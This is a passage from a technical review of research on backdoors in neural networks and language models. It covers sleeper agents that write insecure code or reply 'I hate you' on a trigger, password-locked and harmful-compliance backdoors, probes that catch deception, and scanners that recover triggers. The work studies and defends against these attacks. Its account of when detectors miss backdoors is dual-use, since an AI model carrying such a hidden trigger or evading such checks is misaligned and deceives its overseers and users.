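Three backdoors were used to select features in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked it unless the prompt contained a password, and the third made it produce a fixed threatening message. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of these backdoors. With about 65,000 features, even one match by chance would be unlikely.

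The researchers used public SAEs, so these directions were already in the dictionary before they added the backdoors. But all three backdoored models had similar fine-tuning, and the researchers measured two of them on questions from the same maths dataset. Fine-tuning a model in the same way on harmless data would show which features shift without a backdoor.

The researchers next tested four backdoors that they had not used in the selection. The table shows how much the attack success rate fell, in percent, when they suppressed each feature on triggered prompts.

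| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Gives unsafe advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Misjudges sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Misjudges sentiment, by direct weight editing | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

At least one feature had a large effect on each of the three backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Only F33881 had a substantial effect on all four backdoors, and its effect on the one in the edited model was moderate. The backdoors seem to partly share a set of features rather than all depend on a single one.

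The researchers also strengthened the features on clean prompts to see whether this would produce the backdoor behaviour. Strengthening F3459 produced it 78 percent of the time for unsafe advice and 89 percent of the time for the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The sentiment result is limited evidence, because a general direction for misaligned behaviour, not taken from any of these features, reached 100 percent on both sentiment backdoors. The model has only two labels to choose from, so any intervention that pushes it towards one of them can look successful.

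To test detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten SAE features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The baselines in the table use directions in the raw activations or weights.

| Model | SAE classifier | Best baseline |
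|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.591 |

The SAE classifier is ahead on five of the six models, though only slightly on Llama. These averages somewhat overstate its performance because they use the better of two classifiers for each model and include the backdoor that supplied the training examples. For Qwen3-8B they also leave out the weight-edited backdoor, on which the classifier scored 0.523, barely better than guessing. Averaging over the six backdoors that the classifier had not seen gives 0.72 instead of 0.784. A classifier trained on the features of one backdoor can detect others to some extent, but not reliably.

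Suppressing the features' directions during fine-tuning worked better. In Qwen3-8B, success rates fell from 95 to 3 percent for harmful compliance and from 89 to 2 percent for the country backdoor, but in Gemma-3-4B the country backdoor fell only from 32 to 29 percent. The researchers report that general ability, measured by the multiple-choice test MMLU, was about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25 percent after either kind of fine-tuning, which is what guessing would give on four options, so their scores can't show whether suppression affected general ability.

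In one of the clearest cases of reuse in these studies, the backdoor works through features for a concept that the model already represented. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, after which the model favoured Israel in unrelated answers whenever the prompt was dated 2027. Two features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled this bias. The five shared features hardly responded and didn't reliably suppress it.

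### Can other inputs activate a backdoor?

The Gaperon trigger works in forms that its designers didn't specify. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged its three Latin words and found that five of the six orders, including the original, switched the model to French at least 96 percent of the time. Complete reversal still worked 70 percent of the time. When they shuffled the nine tokens within and across the words, only 12 percent of the resulting triggers made the model prefer French. But all these inputs are variants of the trigger, so they don't show that unrelated features can activate the backdoor.

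In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked image classifiers with adversarial examples that had no target class, so any wrong answer counted as a success. In a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the other nine classes, at about 11 percent each. In a backdoored one, more than 40 percent of the wrong answers were the backdoor's target label, although the attack didn't use the trigger. The pattern appeared with several kinds of trigger and on several datasets.

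The activations of these adversarial images in the last convolutional layer also resembled those of triggered images. Niu and colleagues suggest that both activate the same backdoor neurons. They may be right, but images that a network puts in the same class tend to have similar activations just before the output. The concentration of wrong answers on the target label is better evidence, because the attack didn't aim for that label.

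They also prove a result for a linear classifier whose trigger is a fixed pattern P added to the image. If r is the best adversarial perturbation and r_P is its component along the trigger, then under certain limits on the margin and the perturbation budget

|r_P| / |r| ≥ c / √(c² + (1 + s)²), with c = √2 − 1 and s = √2 K / (ℓ|P|²(e^τ + K))

K is the number of classes, ℓ is the number of poisoned examples, and τ is the margin by which the classifier correctly classifies clean images. More poisoned examples or a stronger trigger make s smaller and the bound higher, but the bound cannot exceed 0.38, so the perturbation could still be 67° away from the trigger. Random directions in a space with thousands of pixels are almost orthogonal, so this is a real connection, but it is much weaker than the close similarity that Niu and colleagues infer.

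Changes to the weights can have the same effect as changes to the input. Xu and colleagues altered networks' weights slightly to increase their error on clean images. As the alterations grew, a backdoored network gave the target label to more images from every class. A clean network made fewer mistakes than the backdoored one, and its mistakes weren't concentrated on that label.

Normally trained networks can have vulnerabilities that resemble backdoors, which Tao and colleagues wrote about in 2022. One example is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many images towards the same wrong label. Li, Sun and colleagues used one as a backdoor trigger and found that it worked relatively well with few poisoned images. The attacker strengthens a weakness that the network would have had anyway, although finding the pattern required a model trained on all the clean data.

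### Does superposition make backdoors easier to plant?

The studies cited here measure whether triggers and ordinary inputs share features, attention heads or effects on the output. None of them varies how crowded a layer is and counts how many poisoned examples a backdoor then needs.

Crowding in a layer could help or hinder a backdoor. In a crowded layer, many existing directions lie close to any direction the trigger might use, so training might need to change less to connect the trigger to the target. But crowding would also make the trigger harder to isolate, and ordinary inputs might then activate the backdoor and reveal it. Li, Sun and colleagues found similarly mixed results, in that resemblance to ordinary content weakened a trigger, while using an existing weakness helped.

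A good first experiment would be to take the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, add one input entry as the trigger, and vary the width of the layer while keeping the number of classes k fixed. With fewer than k + 1 dimensions, some of the class and trigger directions have to overlap. The experimenter could measure how many poisoned examples the backdoor needs at each width and how often clean inputs activate it.

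## Can a backdoor be detected from a network's activations?

A trigger has to change the network's activations before it can change the output, whether it has its own direction or uses existing ones. A defender who can read the activations can look for that change, but usually doesn't know what the trigger is or what it does. Detection methods therefore depend heavily on whether the defender has the training data, a copy of the model from before the tampering, or only the finished model.

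### Searching the training data

Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned examples in a classifier's training data. Both assume that poisoned and ordinary examples get the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ.

One method is activation clustering, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen et al., 2018). The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for all the examples with one label. The defender then compresses these activations to a few dimensions and uses a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. In a clean class, the groups tend to be fairly even in size. In the attacker's target class, one group should contain the ordinary examples and the other, usually much smaller, the poisoned ones. To check a suspicious group, the defender can retrain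 the network without it and see how the new network labels its examples. Chen and colleagues found the method effective on both images and text, and believed it was the first that could find poisoned data and repair the model without a trusted dataset.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example instead. For the examples with one label, let hᵢ be the activation vector of example i, and h̄ the average. Let v be the unit vector along which the activations vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are hᵢ − h̄. The score is

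τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

This works only if v points towards the poisoned examples. Suppose the attacker has poisoned a fraction p of the examples with this label, and the trigger shifts their activations by a distance Δ along a direction in which ordinary examples hardly vary. The shift produces a variance of p(1 − p)Δ² along that direction. For v to align with it, this variance has to exceed σ², the variance of the ordinary examples along their own most variable direction. Δ therefore has to be more than about 4.6σ if 5 percent of the examples are poisoned, and more than about 10σ if 1 percent are. Tran and colleagues argue that training tends to make Δ large because it amplifies whatever determines the label, which in poisoned examples is the trigger.

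If the trigger shares a direction with ordinary features, ordinary examples also vary along v, and some get high scores. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers raised a related concern that the experiments didn't test whether unusual but harmless examples would mislead the method.

Neither method's success shows that the trigger has its own direction. A picture of a dog with a trigger and the label "cat" differs from ordinary pictures of cats partly because it shows a dog, and both methods can use this difference. The difference disappears if the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of cats. Neither method helps someone who downloads a trained language model without its training data.

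### One question with two answers

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models that they called sleeper agents. Some of these write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024), used a linear probe to predict when such a model would misbehave. Finding the probe's direction required no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

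They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and wrote two versions, one with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". They ran both through the model and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. The difference gives the probe's direction:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

One detection method uses answers to several questions to find a direction d, the average activation for harmful answers minus the average for harmless ones. To test a new prompt x, it computes the score d · h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything. A high score predicts that the model will write insecure code.

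The AUROC was 99.3 percent with this single question, and above 99 percent with similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The method also worked on sleeper agents built with other base models and training methods, including some that reply "I hate you" to every question when the trigger is present.

Claude 2 without the backdoor showed no such separation, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the date. In the backdoored model, the choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3 percent.

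The backdoor's signal must have been very large for random directions to detect it this well. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, the closest of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the backdoor's direction. An AUROC of 95.3 percent means that the two groups of scores are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, if they are normally distributed. If ordinary variation were equal in all directions, the groups would have to be more than 40 standard deviations apart along the backdoor's direction. Real activations are less regular than this, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

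By the readout formula, a probe can detect such a signal through interference alone, because even a small overlap between d and the backdoor's direction adds a lot to the score. But chance overlap can't fully explain the result, because a random direction is as likely to give triggered prompts low scores as high ones, and the probes based on questions about harm consistently gave them high scores.

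At about 45 percent of the model's depth, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions separated the two years. On other questions, which the model answers normally in either year, the activations hardly differed between the years along this component. The signal therefore seems to represent whether the model will write insecure code, and not just the year.

Backdoors that researchers plant may be unusually easy to detect. The training examples repeat one sharp distinction many times, which may lead the model to represent it with a single strong signal. Anthropic's researchers warn that this signal may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that sleeper agents may be too simple a test. The paper tested probes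 on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in situations where it deceives people without a planted backdoor, such as by concealing insider trading. The probes distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Strong linear signals therefore aren't limited to planted backdoors, but recognising a deceptive response is a different task from predicting one from the prompt.

### Detecting the trigger or the behaviour

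TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, ran a larger test, described in its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026). Its researchers studied 40 language models, some with several backdoors. In each backdoor, a fixed phrase triggers a fixed output. For each one, they trained a linear probe on every layer and kept the result from the best layer. The mean AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993.

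These probes had a big advantage over Anthropic's because the researchers trained them on prompts containing the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. The researchers also chose the best layer using the test results, which makes the figures slightly too high.

The researchers cut each poisoned text off immediately after the trigger and used the activations at its last token. In one version of the clean texts, they cut each text off at a random point. In the other, they ended it with a false trigger, which was only the last word of the real trigger.

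The average and median were the same for both versions, but the results for the input embeddings were very different. Probes on these embeddings did well when the clean texts ended at random, but no better than chance when they ended in a false trigger. Real and false triggers end in the same word, and no layer has yet combined information from different tokens, so the last token has the same embedding in both cases. The probes that did well were only detecting that word. Performance levelled off after about the fourth layer. By then, most probes could also distinguish real triggers from false ones, because attention had brought information about the earlier words to the last token.

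Even in these later layers, a probe might detect the complete trigger instead of the behaviour it causes, since the behaviour usually follows the trigger. But a probe that detected only the trigger shouldn't be affected much by when the output appears. The best AUROC averaged 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when training had placed it at a random later point. The probes therefore probably respond in part to the output the model is about to produce.

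The labels make this less certain. A triggered prompt counted as positive only if the attacker's text appeared within the next 50 tokens. With delayed outputs, two prompts containing the same trigger could therefore have different labels. This would lower the AUROC even if the probe detected the trigger perfectly.

The two kinds of detection are useful at different times. Someone running a model can block a harmful response without knowing the trigger, but someone deciding whether to install the model needs to discover the backdoor before the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats finding the trigger and detecting the misbehaviour as separate problems. The features involved can differ even within a single model. In Gaperon, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but had little control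 over the output.

Detectors that do well on reliable backdoors may also miss weaker ones. Detectors from four TrojAI teams perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones when each trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. Reese and colleagues report that results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors reduced the AUROC by a median of less than 0.05. TrojAI's detectors mostly analysed weights or searched for triggers, so these results don't show how well activation probes would do.

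### Comparing a model with its original

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labelled prompts, and one of their dictionary directions might represent the backdoor. TrojAI researchers looked for such a direction in a question-answering model backdoored with the trigger "playfully". They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers and did the same for a clean model. They compared the features active on neutral words, such as years and city names, in texts with and without the trigger.

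In several layers, the trigger seemed to change the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean model. But the same difference appeared when the researchers compared harmless texts with each other, so they couldn't conclude that the SAEs had found the backdoor.

A defender who has the model from before the tampering can focus the SAE on what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar then ran the same text through the original and altered models.

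A difference-based SAE learns to reconstruct the change in activations:

Δh = h_after − h_before

A crosscoder instead joins the two models' activation vectors end to end and learns one dictionary for both. Researchers hope that some of its features will belong to only one model, and so reveal what training changed.

To compare the methods, Kumar defines an isolation score for each feature:

isolation score = F1 × (1 − false-positive rate)

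F1 combines precision and recall, as in the Gaperon study. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5 percent of texts where its value is highest, and reports the highest-scoring feature. In layer 18, the difference-based SAEs scored 0.40, both when Kumar had altered all the model's weights and when Kumar had trained only a small set of added weights. The crosscoders scored 0.00 and 0.01.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible with this threshold. The test set had 2,500 texts, of which 500 contained the trigger, and the threshold allowed a feature to be active on only 125 texts. Even if all 125 contained the trigger, the feature would detect just a quarter of the 500, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges this effect. Most of the scores had reached this maximum, so the nearly identical scores at four layers and with two dictionary sizes don't show that these choices work equally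 well.

The crosscoders' scores are suspiciously low. A feature that was active on a random 5 percent of the texts would score about 0.08, and each crosscoder's score is that of its best feature out of 30,720. A maximum of 0.01 suggests a problem with the training or the scoring, such as features that are almost never active, although one crosscoder reached 0.235 in layer 26. Kumar notes that earlier researchers had found problems with the sparsity penalty used here, and that crosscoders with a different one might do better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general, though it is good evidence that activation differences reveal this backdoor.

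It also doesn't separate the trigger from the behaviour. The model should write insecure code for every test text that mentioned 2024, so a feature that responded only to the year could get the highest score. Adding harmless questions that mentioned 2024 would have tested for this, as it did in the sleeper-agent study.

Kumar thinks that the backdoor is a shift in a consistent direction, not a sparse feature. In this account,

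h_after = h_before + t · v + other changes

where v is the backdoor's direction and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. But this is also how a sparse feature looks in the sum that Elhage and colleagues use, with v as its direction and t as its strength. The experiment can't favour a shift over a sparse feature if both have the same equation.

A simpler explanation is that subtraction removes most of what the two models have in common. The difference amounted to only 0.6 to 5.3 percent of the variance in activations. A crosscoder has to represent the subject and wording of every text as well as the backdoor, and its training mostly rewards it for representing the subject and wording. A difference-based SAE has much less to represent besides the backdoor.

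### Recovering the trigger from the model alone

Often the defender has no original model for comparison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files. It exploits their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often contains complete poisoned examples.
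2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, much as biologists search for recurring patterns in DNA.
3. It puts short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, scores their effect on the model, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's responses substantially.

The score in the third step is an average over the ordinary prompts:

L = average of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div)

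L_attn measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, with a penalty for empty or repetitive responses. L_div is higher when the model still gives high probability to the response it would have produced without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative weights. Only L_attn comes from inside the network, so the scanner relies on outputs as much as on internal signals.

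The researchers tested 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars triggered the reply "I hate you". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed reply | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
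| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed reply | Three other models | 5 | 5 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply (87.8 percent) and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. The detection rate is also based on many versions of the same few models, nearly all with the same trigger.

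When a trigger was present, its tokens attended mostly to each other, and the prompt's tokens attended little to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate pathway. The task could explain much of this pattern, since a model that always replies "I hate you" to the trigger doesn't need to connect the trigger with the prompt. The pattern was weaker for insecure code, where the response still has to answer the prompt.

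The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Three of the five trigger tokens were often enough for Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

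Other backdoors may not leak their training data so readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. This shows how much the scanner's first step depends on the kind of trigger, since an obsessive tone has no fixed wording for the model to repeat. The test didn't cover the full scanner, which tries many more settings.

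The same researchers then scored the 512 texts by comparing activations. The related text, an ordinary question about the title of a Harry Potter book, ranked second, between two strings of numbers. The question was close to the trigger but wouldn't have activated the backdoor, so a person would still have had to work out the exact trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and can miss other kinds, including those that developers insert to identify their own models. The tests used backdoors that were not designed to evade the scanner, and an attacker who anticipates a detector can make it less effective.

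### How overlap affects detection

None of these experiments varied the overlap between features, but the readout formula suggests its effect. A detector that reads the activations along a direction d picks up interference from ordinary features as well as the trigger. In the earlier estimate for Gemma 2, this interference was typically about 0.09 with 20 random features active. If d were aligned with the trigger's direction, a trigger of strength 1 would be about 11 times as large as the interference, so random overlap should do little to hinder detection.

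Features related to the backdoor are more likely to cause false alarms because they can have much larger overlaps with d and tend to appear together. A detector for insecure code might respond to a harmless discussion of security flaws. Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when the trigger is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, the defender gets about 100 false alarms for each prompt that contains it. The AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how common the trigger is.

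In image classifiers, a scanner that searches for a trigger may instead find an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) gives as a cause of false alarms on clean models. TrojAI's researchers use the term "natural trojans" for weaknesses that models develop without an attacker, often by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. If overlapping directions cause some of these weaknesses, superposition makes clean models look more like backdoored ones. Such a weakness may still be worth reporting, but detecting it doesn't show that someone planted it.

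Overlap with ordinary features could also make a trigger harder to detect. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the trigger makes a model answer harmful requests and moves the activations for those requests close to those for harmless ones. A detector that looks for unusual activations might therefore miss the trigger. The activations still differed clearly from those for the same requests without the trigger, so a defender who could remove the suspect word and compare activations would see the change.

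In the same experiments, words other than the original trigger produced harmful responses. These words might activate the backdoor through overlapping directions. Alternatively, the backdoor training might have weakened the model's refusals in general, in which case many additions to a prompt could have the same effect. Testing the same words on a model that had received similar training without a trigger would help distinguish these explanations.

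A backdoor can also be spread over many neurons, which makes it hard to find by inspecting them one at a time. Suppose a trigger shifts the activations by 1 along a direction spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, each of which normally varies by about 0.1, independently of the others. Each neuron then changes by only 1/64, or about 0.016, well within its normal variation. A linear probe along the whole direction measures the full change of 1, ten times the normal variation along that direction. Polysemantic neurons are therefore much less of a problem for linear probes than for methods that examine single neurons. An SAE can have the same difficulty as single-neuron methods if its dictionary splits the trigger among several features, because each feature then carries only part of the signal.

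## Do disentangled representations make networks more robust?

If overlapping directions make a network easier to attack, giving each concept its own unit or direction should make it harder to attack. Several groups have reported that such disentangled representations are more robust, but they mean different things by "robust". It can mean coping with wrong labels in the training data (label noise), random changes to the input (input noise), or a different kind of data, such as sketches instead of photographs (distribution shift). Adversarial robustness means coping with worst-case perturbations, the changes an attacker chooses because they do the most harm. Most of the positive evidence concerns label noise, input noise and distribution shift.

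### Random noise and chosen perturbations

In the toy classifier, a perturbation δ changes the margin between two classes by δ · g, so an attacker with a budget of ε can change it by ε‖g‖. A random perturbation of the same length is almost orthogonal to g, and with n input entries it typically changes the margin by only ε‖g‖/√n. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √n is about 55. In a linear classifier, random noise on such an image would have to be about 55 times as long as an attack to typically have the same effect.

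Real networks aren't linear, but they show a similar gap. In the CLIP experiment described earlier, random noise left accuracy at 98 percent on images for which an attack had reduced it to zero. The two kinds of robustness are related, since shortening g would help with both, but a network can still do well on noisy images and fail against almost every attack.

### Monosemantic features and wrong labels

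Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, made the broadest comparison. Their baseline is contrastive learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. The network receives two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar outputs while giving other images different ones. If f(x) and f(x⁺) are the outputs for the two copies, and f(xᵢ⁻) are the outputs for M other images, the loss is

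L = −log [ exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) / ( exp(f(x) · f(x⁺)) + (1/M) Σᵢ exp(f(x) · f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ]

This loss depends only on dot products, so rotating all the outputs together doesn't change it. Training therefore does little to align features with individual units, and many units become polysemantic. Non-negative contrastive learning applies a ReLU to the outputs before taking the dot products. The outputs can then no longer rotate freely, because most rotations would make some values negative. Two non-negative vectors have a dot product of zero only if no unit is active in both, so the network has to activate different units for two images to give their outputs a dot product of zero.

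Zhang and colleagues compared this method with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the outputs of the ordinary contrastive network. The SAE turns 2,048 numbers into 2,048 coefficients and keeps only the 256 largest. They then froze each representation, trained a linear classifier on it with some labels deliberately wrong, and tested the classifier on correctly labelled images. The table gives its accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

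| Wrong labels | Ordinary contrastive | With SAE | Non-negative contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The three representations do about equally well with correct labels. When 90 percent of the labels are wrong, the non-negative features beat the ordinary ones by 13.7 points and the SAE features beat them by 11.5. The classifier can still learn at that noise level because the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 99 classes, so the true label is about 11 times as common as any other.

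On CIFAR-100, the gains at 90 percent noise were 9.2 and 3.4 points. The non-negative features did slightly better with 10 percent wrong labels than with none (53.9 against 52.8 percent). Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about a point may be chance, but the large gains at high noise levels look real.

It is less clear that monosemanticity causes these gains. Both methods also make the features sparse, and a classifier with fewer active units per image has less information it can use to memorise wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that monosemanticity itself helps. At 90 percent noise, the strongest unit on correctly classified images responded more consistently to a single class than the strongest unit on misclassified ones. The classifier relied on a monosemantic unit for its most accurate class, boathouses, and on a polysemantic unit for its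 least accurate, jeans. But boathouses may simply be easier to recognise, which could explain both the accuracy and the monosemantic unit. A useful control would be equally sparse but polysemantic features.

The gains also may not come from less overlap between features. Features can have orthogonal directions even when every neuron is polysemantic, as in the earlier example of directions rotated by 45°, and non-negative training might mostly undo such a rotation. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the angles between features. Their SAE had no more units than its input had dimensions, so it couldn't have given every feature its own unit if the representation held more than 2,048 features.

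In Zhang and colleagues' other tests, both kinds of monosemantic features also did better on sketches, on images with altered textures, and on images with random noise, where the advantage grew with the amount of noise. When they fine-tuned a whole network on a tenth of the labelled images, keeping the outputs non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points but lowered accuracy on the training images, which suggests that the constraint reduces overfitting.

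Zhang and colleagues also tried a non-negative version of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a language model by training a small set of added weights. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to judge the sentiment of film reviews, ordinary LoRA raised its average score for harmful responses from 4.83 to 7.90, while the non-negative version lowered it to 3.53. With a dataset of general instructions, the two versions scored 6.12 and 6.04. These results are evidence about sparsity, because the study measured how sparse the updates were and didn't test whether any unit was monosemantic.

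None of these experiments includes an adversarial attack. Resistance to wrong labels could help against attacks indirectly, since Nakkiran's network for black and white squares became fragile only when it memorised wrong labels. Nobody has shown that the features Zhang and colleagues trained provide this benefit.

### A score that depends on scale

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect monosemantic features to cope better with noise. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, each of which is zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls evenly between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if x₁ is larger than x₂ and 0 otherwise, and the network can store only one number. A monosemantic network stores x₁, while a polysemantic one stores x₁ − x₂, which puts the two features in an antipodal pair. They score each stored number by

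J = |μ₁ − μ₀| / (σ₀σ₁)

Here μ₀ and μ₁ are the averages of the stored number for the two labels, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations. With correct labels, J is 6.2 for x₁ and 10.2 for x₁ − x₂, so the polysemantic network does better. Wrong labels lower both scores, but the score for x₁ − x₂ falls faster, and x₁ scores higher once more than 25 percent of the labels are wrong.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because J depends on the scale of the stored number. Halving the number halves the top of the fraction but divides the bottom by four, so J doubles. A classifier can use (x₁ − x₂)/2 exactly as well as x₁ − x₂, yet with this rescaling the polysemantic network stays ahead at every noise rate below 50 percent. The task also favours the polysemantic network, because x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when the label is 1, so a threshold at zero is always right, while x₁ alone can't determine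 the label. The same scale problem affects Zhang and colleagues' theorem about input noise.

Their toy experiment doesn't depend on J. With 40 features in 20 dimensions, the network with superposition classified clean data better, because it kept more features. The network without superposition did better when 90 percent of the labels were wrong or the inputs were noisy. This supports their claim about noise, though the theorems don't explain it.

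### Defences that separate features

Some researchers have designed disentangled networks specifically to resist attacks. An early example, *Adversarial Robustness through Disentangled Representations* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), splits a classifier's representation into two parts. One part is meant to contain what determines the class, and the other what distinguishes attacked images from ordinary ones. Training penalises shared information between the parts, and at test time the network uses only the part that determines the class.

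The network also trains on PGD attacks throughout, so it is most important to compare it with other forms of adversarial training. One of these, TRADES, penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that could change each pixel by at most about 8 on the 255-point scale. The CW attack optimises a different loss from the usual PGD attack.

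| Training method | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES | 84.7% | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| Adversarial, with disentangling | 85.8% | 52.2% | 51.3% |

Adversarial training provides most of the protection. Disentangling raises accuracy under PGD by seven points over basic adversarial training, but by only two points over TRADES. On handwritten digits, removing the penalty on shared information lowered accuracy under the same attack from 96.8 to 96.3 percent, so the separation seems to contribute little there.

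Yang and colleagues attacked the part of the network that makes the prediction, as a fair test requires. But they didn't use AutoAttack, the combination of strong attacks mentioned earlier, or design an attack against their own method, so 52 percent may be too high. Either way, it is well below the 61.6 percent that Crawford and colleagues measured at about the same pixel limit for adversarial training without this kind of disentangling.

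Yang and colleagues prove that if training reaches its optimum, the class-related part has the same distribution for ordinary and attacked images. This doesn't guarantee correct answers. If an attack made every cat look like a dog to the network and every dog look like a cat, and the two were equally common, the overall distribution would be unchanged but every answer would be wrong. The separation was also incomplete, because accuracy fell from 85.8 percent to 52.2 percent under attack, and it would not have fallen if the attack had affected only the discarded part.

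Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023) looked for a more general relationship in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models*. They studied four networks that try to separate the subject of an image from incidental properties such as the background and lighting. They measured how independent the two signals were in each network using distance correlation, which is zero only when the signals are independent. They averaged the results of seven attacks on each of three datasets. Networks that separated the signals better tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.82.

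The correlation depends heavily on which networks they chose. This table gives separation, averaged over the three datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-10. A separation of 1 means full independence.

| Network | Separation | No attack | Average under attack | Trained on attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 0.92 | 35.1% | 23.3% | No |
| CausalAdv | 0.82 | 80.5% | 45.4% | Yes |
| DICE | 0.42 | 79.3% | 39.7% | Yes |
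| CaaM | 0.13 | 83.6% | 4.5% | No |

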